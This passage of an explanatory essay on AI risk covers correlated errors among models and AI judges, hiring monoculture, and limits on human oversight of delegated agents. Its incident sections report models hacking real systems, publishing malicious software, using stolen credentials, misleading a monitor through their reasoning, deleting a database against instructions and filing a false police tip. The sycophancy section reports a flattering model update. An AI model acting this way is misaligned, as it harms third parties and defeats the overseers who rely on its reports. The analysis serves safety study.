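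The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made the novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. If the real effect were 1.4, it would compound across steps, making a project with five such steps in a row about five times as likely to succeed, assuming the steps were independent.

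The two studies probably differ because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as handling materials properly and noticing when something has gone wrong. A novice can copy a correct procedure from a screen without being able to carry it out. This is also a reason to doubt that higher scores on written tests will lead directly to success in the lab.

For the membership test, AI's ability to give novices expert-level written answers is a measured capability, but its ability to get them through the laboratory work is not. The whole pathway therefore does not pass in the strong form for novices. It is less clear whether it passes on trend. Models have clearly improved at written biology, but a single laboratory trial can't establish a trend in what people achieve with them, so the forecast has to assume that at least some of the written skill will carry over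 to the laboratory.

The models in that trial were already outdated when its results appeared in February 2026, and developers have released several generations since. A repeat with current models would have the same problem, because recruiting novices and running experiments take months. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

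## Many systems making the same mistake

When AI work is cheap, an obvious way to protect against its mistakes is to have more AI systems check it. A company might have ten systems check every piece of work for less than it used to pay one person. If each system misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten systems share a blind spot, a kind of fault that none of them can detect, which makes up 5% of all faults. Each system can still have an overall miss rate of 10% if it misses about 5.3% of the other faults, so testing the systems one at a time would show the same miss rate as before. But about one fault in twenty now gets past all ten. Out of a million faults, 50,000 would get through, while ten independent systems would almost certainly catch every one. Most of the extra systems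 are also a waste of money, since two together miss 5.3% of faults and ten together miss 5.0%.

Correlated failure means that several systems fail on the same cases more often than independent systems would. One cause is algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and later researchers extended it to similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. Organisations can also fail together because they share a cloud or software supplier, or because one failure triggers another, but models can make the same mistakes without either. Today's models already make many of the same mistakes, so a threat model based on correlated failure can pass the strong form of the membership test.

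### How many opinions a group is worth

Researchers measure the overlap between two systems' errors with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one system's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 if the two always fail together. For N systems with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent systems is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. A group's average error rate varies by chance between sets of questions, and varies less in a larger group. N_eff is the number of independent systems whose average would vary as much as the real group's.

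| Correlation between errors | What 10 systems are worth | What 40 systems are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The limit is 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a million systems are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

In the ten-checker example the correlation is 0.47, which makes the ten systems worth about 1.9 independent ones (N_eff). That figure understates the danger, because 1.9 independent systems would all miss only about 1.3% of faults, whereas the ten checkers all miss 5%. N_eff is therefore a poor guide to how often every system fails at once, although it is a good guide to how much evidence a vote contains.

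### Models that err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

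Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the models.

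More recent models show the same tendency. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models chose correctly only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

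These figures suggest, roughly, that progress makes AI safer by making shared mistakes rarer, but also makes a second model less useful for catching the mistakes that remain. With the small models, both judges in a typical pair would be wrong about 16% of the time, and the second would catch 53% of the first one's mistakes. With the three leading models, both would be wrong only about 5% of the time, but the second would catch just 40% of the first one's mistakes.

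Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a close match to the ten-checker example. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single model.

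That study counted an answer as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable answers. Forecasting questions have clearer answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions about real events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had started to copy the models' errors, although the study was too small to rule it out.

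### Many copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of a single model, and the copies' mistakes overlap even more. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of a small Llama model bet against each other on the answers to questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no real difference to accuracy.

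Copies of a model can be expected to agree with each other, but Begin and colleagues attribute the strength of that agreement to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models have rated more highly. They compared versions of the Tülu 3 model from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion.

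Hossain and colleagues did not find the same effect. When they gave three small models a related kind of training, the average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results could both be right if preference training makes one model more consistent, so that its copies agree more often, without making different models more alike. In that case, preference training would not explain why models from rival companies share so many errors.

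Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four families of small models, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those levels, ten copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents running different models to about 2.2. Telling the copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making them less accurate.

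The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. All the questions in the main experiments had two options and came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models learn from text written by people who hold those misconceptions, so they probably share more errors on this test than on most others.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

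Researchers have studied monoculture most closely in hiring, where many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. This can happen in normal conditions, whereas people had mostly worried about failures in unusual ones.

In an example with invented numbers, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own interviewers rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. A commercial algorithm does better, with 68%, 16% and 16%, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

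| What both firms use | Chance that either hires the outstanding applicant | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Their own interviewers | 88% | 44% |
| The shared algorithm | 84% | 42% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival still uses interviewers, switching raises its chance from 44% to 49%, and if its rival has already switched, from 41% to 42%. So both switch, and both end up worse off, with a 42% chance instead of the 44% they had when both used interviewers. This happens because a second firm using the same ranking repeats the first firm's mistake, while a firm with its own interviewers would take a fresh look at anyone the first overlooked.

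Kim and colleagues simulated a larger market using real CVs. Twenty firms each used a language model, chosen at random from 20, to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. The figure would have been 75% if every firm had used the same model, and 0.3% if every firm had picked interviewees at random. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the number of applicants rejected everywhere, but it was still far higher than chance would produce. The researchers acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

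*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence from real employers. It uses records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a simple classifier for each position, not a language model, compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff.

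On average, the software rejected 42% of applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Of those who applied to four, 10% were rejected from all four, compared with about 3% if each position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants. Bommasani and colleagues then ran about 940 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant who tried positions related to their earlier choices would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

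It is less clear how much of this is due to monoculture, because a weak applicant might be rejected by ten unrelated companies too. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent fake applications to 108 large American firms and the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But those researchers had tried to make the CVs equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for the firms to agree about. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them with several employers. That is a drawback of having a single supplier, but it comes from shared data about the applicant as well as from similar models.

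### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models can get the same questions wrong without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 5% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones wrong. If their errors on any given question are independent, their errors across the whole test still have a correlation of 0.40, the same as Begin's figure for different models.

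In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested whether question difficulty could explain the published results. (Garg also worked on Kim's study, and Raghavan on the 2021 paper that set out the theory of monoculture.) They applied item response theory, a method from exam design, to the two leaderboards Kim had used. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then uses them to predict how often each model should be right. When the researchers checked for agreement beyond those predictions, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

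Their second experiment shows why this is inconclusive. When they applied the method only to OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found almost no correlation. The correlation between OpenAI's models appeared when they added other companies' models. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look very hard. In the ten-checker example, the method would classify the 5% of faults in the blind spot as extremely difficult, and the checkers would appear independent.

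Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not tell whether the models on the smaller leaderboard had shared flaws. On the larger one, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than the subjects they were good at, so the researchers concluded that there was some monoculture.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli measured it by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty explained no more than about a third of the panel's shortfall on any of three datasets. Hossain and colleagues used the results of weaker models. After they adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between leading models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. These checks are also imperfect, since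 questions that are hard for people or weaker models may not be hard for the best models. Still, they suggest that difficulty is only part of the explanation.

For safety, the total number of shared failures matters, whatever their cause. A dangerous fault that ten systems miss does the same damage whether they miss it because it is hard to find or because of their training. The cause does affect which remedy will work. If models from different companies miss a fault because of their training, a model trained on different data may catch it. Buying from another supplier won't help if the fault is too hard for all current models.

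Training a model again may not help either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by randomness in training from those caused by gaps in the data. If training is stable in a particular mathematical sense, repeating it on the same data can make shared errors from randomness exponentially rarer. To reduce shared errors from gaps, developers need more data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual condition. A training set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with the condition, and every model trained on that set could then make the same mistake about it. With 5,000 patients, the chance falls to 0.7%.

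### Does a shared algorithm do much harm?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture is as harmful as people think, even where it exists. They point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though monoculture may change which ten. Once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next has to choose someone else, so rejection by one firm does not lead to rejection by all of them.

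Kim's results partly support them. When each firm in the simulation had one vacancy and each applicant could take only one job, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if the firms shared a single model. But the best applicants were less likely to be hired.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent algorithms can together make better choices than one algorithm of similar quality. They propose combining them. In their simulations, firms that all used the average of many separate scores made better hires than firms that each used their own score. They admit that collecting all those scores may be impractical. They also cite a mathematical limit on the damage. If firms are free to choose their methods, total welfare will be at least half of the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit for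 a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare.

The objection they find most persuasive is that a shared system may stop people from discovering their mistakes. If it underrates an option at first, nobody tries that option again, so nobody learns that it was good. With several separate systems, at least one is more likely to keep trying it.

These are good arguments about hiring, but they depend on only one firm being able to hire each person. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this and contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice for future work. Safety checks are more like film awards, because every system can miss the same flaw in a program.

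The limits on lost welfare also concern averages, and monoculture can be dangerous without changing the average. Suppose 100 hospitals each use AI to check prescriptions, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The expected number of failures is one a year whether the hospitals use separate systems or the same one. With separate systems, failures would usually affect one or two hospitals at a time, and others could take their patients. With a single system, there would be a 1% chance every year that all 100 failed together, leaving patients with nowhere else to go. Similarly, an attacker who finds a way past one model's safeguards can use it against everyone who relies on that model.

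### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers increasingly use AI to grade models' answers and watch for bad behaviour, so shared errors are a problem for safety work itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It often overrates models from its own company even more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges favour models similar to themselves.

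Ordinary tests of a monitor can hide this weakness. Suppose an AI agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of the mistakes that human testers plant. The developer would expect one task in 1,000 to go wrong unnoticed. But if the monitor is a similar model and misses 60% of the agent's own mistakes, the true figure is six in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that is 6,000 unnoticed mistakes instead of the expected 1,000.

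Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Developers use AI judges' verdicts to train new models, so those models could learn any error the judges share.

Adding weaker models can provide more independent evidence. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the group's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models made more errors, and on the same dataset the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Small models may therefore be more useful for flagging possible problems than for voting with equal weight.

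People also make the same mistakes as each other, but apparently less often. Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, depending on the dataset, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of examples with trusted answers, so that developers can check which mistakes their judges share before relying on the judges' agreement.

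### One update for everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

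OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished by Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. If 500 million people had been using dozens of unrelated assistants, one company's bad update would have affected only a fraction of them.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks partly because one of them had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had started rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. It then tested the new version with a small group of users and judged the results partly by the same kind of feedback. Those users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery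 in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

Central control also let OpenAI fix the problem within days by replacing the model for everyone. The company has since added tests for flattery to its release process, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. Releasing updates gradually can limit how many people a bad one reaches, but only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI had a chance to notice this one in its small trial, but decided to go ahead with the release based on the trial's results.

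## Handing decisions and actions to AI

People at OpenAI decided to release the flattering update and could have held it back. But when a company lets an AI agent send payments or change software by itself, a mistake can take effect before anyone has a chance to object.

Delegation means giving an AI system authority to decide or act without a person approving each step. An organisation controls what the system may decide, what it has access to, and whether anyone checks its actions before they take effect. Giving the system more authority or access, or checking it less, increases the harm that the same model can do.

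For example, suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and gets one payment in 1,000 wrong. It starts with 10,000 invoices a month from one office and may pay up to £500 on each. A clerk catches nine in ten of its mistakes before the money leaves. If each mistake the clerk misses costs the full £500, the company loses about £500 a month.

| Change | Uncaught mistakes a month | Cost of each | Monthly loss |
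|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | £500 | £500 |
| Authority: the limit rises to £50,000 | 1 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Access: the agent pays for 20 offices | 20 | £500 | £10,000 |
| Checking: the clerk stops | 10 | £500 | £5,000 |
| All three | 200 | £50,000 | £10 million |

The model is equally accurate in every row. The effects multiply, so a manager who approved each change separately could easily underestimate the combined loss.

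Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use a similar scheme to analyse how people might lose control of AI. They look at a system's affordances (its means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection), its permissions (what it may do with them) and its deployment context (the job it does and the setting it does it in). For example, an agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish any. Permissions also affect how well users can check what an agent does, because an agent that may run any code can do so without its user knowing.

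Stix and colleagues chose these factors because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. An organisation can decide what to connect a system to without waiting for an answer. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, an old rule in computer security called least privilege.

### Why people approve less and less

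Asking a person to approve every step makes an agent much slower. If a job has 200 steps and the agent takes five seconds on each, it can finish in about 17 minutes. If a person also takes 30 seconds to approve each step, the job takes almost two hours. At £30 an hour, the approvals cost £50, and that cost stays the same while the price of the AI falls. A company that drops the approvals can finish seven jobs in the time a rival that keeps them needs for one.

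Stix and colleagues expect that even organisations that start out careful will give AI systems more access and permissions, and more sensitive work, as the systems become more useful. They think rivalry between companies and between states will add to the pressure, especially where people believe the winner will take everything. They don't estimate how fast this will happen.

Users of coding agents already let them act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something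 looks wrong.

Watching an AI system works well when a mistake develops slowly, but is much less useful when the damage is immediate. In one case that Stix and colleagues cite, an AI system deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code.

### A million actions and a hundred reviewers

A company whose agents take a million actions a day might employ 100 reviewers, each checking 200 actions a day, or one every 2.4 minutes over eight hours. Together they could check 20,000 actions, so 98% would take effect without review. Checking everything would take 5,000 reviewers. If the agents took ten times as many actions and the number of reviewers stayed the same, 99.8% would go unreviewed.

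If AI agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, there are 100 harmful actions a day. Reviewers who check 2% of all actions at random will see about two of them. If an AI monitor picks out the most suspicious 2% for review, and that 2% includes nine in ten of the harmful actions, the reviewers will see 90. A monitor that tends to miss the same problems as the agents would find fewer.

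Most actions don't need a check beforehand, because someone can undo them later. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, 8,000 of the million actions would be irreversible, and the 100 reviewers could check them all in less than half their time.

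Reviewers' limited capacity is a serious problem mainly when nobody can tell in advance which actions matter. This can be hard to tell because an action that is easy to reverse at first can have effects that are not. A programmer can reverse an agent's change to a billing program on the day the agent makes it, but can't undo the thousands of wrong bills the program has sent by the end of the month.

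### How well people check

People who review an AI's work may accept mistakes they would not have made working alone. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than it deserves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% and 46% correctly.

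So even the experts were wrong on more than half of the scans where the suggestion was wrong. If the clerk in the invoice example caught only 45% of the agent's mistakes instead of 90%, the number getting through each month would rise from one to 5.5, even though the company's rules would still require a person to check every payment.

Constant approval may make this worse. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure isn't evidence of carelessness. But someone who almost always says yes might stop reading the requests.

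People may also lose the skills they need to check an AI or take over from it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

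If lost skill caused the whole fall, doctors working without the AI would miss adenomas in about six more patients in every 100. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so it can't establish that lost skill was the cause. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original rate, so something else may have changed too, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload.

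### Models that attacked real systems

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 let us compare how much ability, access and checking mattered. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. In each incident, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in an invented scenario. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. Its instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

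In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

The models needed hacking skill to do this, but Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Safeguards could also have prevented most of the harm. The testers had deliberately left out the ones Anthropic builds into its released models, and the company found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

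The models' tendencies also mattered. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still too high to rely on the models' behavior instead of disconnecting the network from the internet.

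It's risky to judge an agent's actions by the agent's own account of them. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated.

Finding the incidents afterwards was also slow. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026. The company found it only after discovering more records in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

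A similar incident happened without any misconfiguration. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

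### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed milder incidents that required much less skill. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models getting around restrictions on data, exploiting a basic software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact.

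In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip falsely suggesting that it had seen someone who matched a description, though the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

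Advanced ability had almost nothing to do with this incident, since software has been able to fill in web forms for decades. The model had access to live websites, its instructions did not fully limit what it was authorized to do, and nobody checked the form before it was sent. The model sent the tip on July 18, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7 (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). Anthropic's oversight had not stopped the tip, but the website's filter marked it as spam, so it was never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

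### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Many organisations now divide work among teams of agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that teams often act less safely than a single agent running the same model, even though dividing the work might seem to provide extra checking.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. On each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers, who each wrote one part.

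With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs missed about 17 more of the test's 28 sepsis cases on average than single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only one and five points for two less capable ones.

Better models don't always make worse teams. On a second task, building a news recommender without spreading too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

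Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these differences in behaviour. The link was weaker on the news task.

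An agent that sticks to its own part of a job is following instructions, as developers usually want. Rewriting its colleagues' work without permission can be dangerous too.

The researchers tried a group chat and having agents review each other's work, including with instructions to look for safety problems, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file. Giving one agent more authority made the team safer, so giving every agent as little authority as possible isn't always the best policy.

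These results come only from Anthropic's models, and the tasks forced a trade-off between safety and business goals. A team that missed more patients also spent less money, so the gap partly measures how the agents balanced the two goals.

### Military and nuclear decisions

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Delegation could cause one only if people gave AI systems a role where a single mistake can do enormous damage. Stix and colleagues call the result a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, access and permission that a malfunction alone could cause a loss of control. They note that current systems are not thought capable of causing such a loss.

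They argue that a society in this state would probably lose control eventually, since nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. Whether that follows depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over 1,000 years. But if the risk started at 0.1% and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2%.

How dangerous an AI system is can depend more on where it is used than on the model. Stix and colleagues contrast a system that transcribes old military documents with one that helps select targets. They think people should never give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

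A less extreme possibility is decision support, in which AI gathers information and recommends a course of action, and an officer decides. The AI has no formal authority, but an officer with only a few minutes can't repeat its analysis, and automation bias may give its recommendation more influence than it was meant to have.

Human judgement has mattered in interpreting missile warnings before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

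An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the officers who check warnings of an attack. Suppose an early-warning system assesses the evidence every hour and wrongly reports an attack one time in a million. It then has about a 0.9% chance of giving a false alarm each year. If officers reject 95% of false alarms, the chance that one gets past them is about 1 in 2,300 a year. If they come to trust the system and reject only half, the chance rises to about 1 in 230. Replacing the system with an AI that gave a tenth as many false alarms would then only bring the risk back to about 1 in 2,300.

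Language models may also give dangerous advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries in simulated crises. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old and no people took part in the decisions, so the study is weak evidence of how a real command would behave with today's AI.

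Governments have accepted some limits on AI's role in nuclear decisions. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should control any decision to use them. The American promise also covers the information that reaches the president. Neither commitment specifies how much time or independent evidence the people in the loop must have.

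### When delegation is limited or safer

According to Decrypt's report on Google's findings, AI wrote most of the company's production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This suggests that companies may hand over much less work than AI can do. However, a person who steers a change has not necessarily checked the result, and the remaining 12% could still be a very large number of changes.

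Companies also have good reason to avoid expensive mistakes. In the earlier example, approving every step cost £50 a job. If one job in 50 would otherwise go wrong and cost £5,000, mistakes would cost an average of £100 a job, so a sensible company would pay for approvals that prevented them. The incentive is weaker when other people bear the cost. If the company had to pay for only a fifth of the damage, mistakes would cost it £20 a job and everyone else £80. The company would then save £30 a job by dropping the approvals.

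In some work, keeping people in charge is more dangerous than handing control to AI. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. It found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

Waymo did this analysis itself, and the results are less informative about deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so even at the human rate, only about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. The cars still make strange mistakes. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and its cars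 kept operating on city streets.

Driving is an unusually suitable task to hand to AI because crashes are easy to count, most do limited damage, and regulators can restrict self-driving cars to roads where they have a good record. Nobody could test an AI's advice on nuclear war this way.

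## Institutions that no longer need people

A company may have good reason to hand one more task to AI. But if enough employers and governments do the same, they may eventually stop needing most people. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and obedience. A government that treats its population badly risks strikes, lower revenue and soldiers who refuse orders. If AI did the work, produced the revenue and enforced the orders, those risks would be much smaller.

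Two threat models start from the idea that institutions may no longer need people. In one, people lose their influence slowly, without anyone planning it. In the other, a small group uses AI to seize power.

### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff a year earlier, described how people could slowly lose influence. He expected trouble to begin with AI that is very good at pursuing goals people can easily measure. He thought AI would probably not cause a catastrophe by suddenly overpowering its creators.

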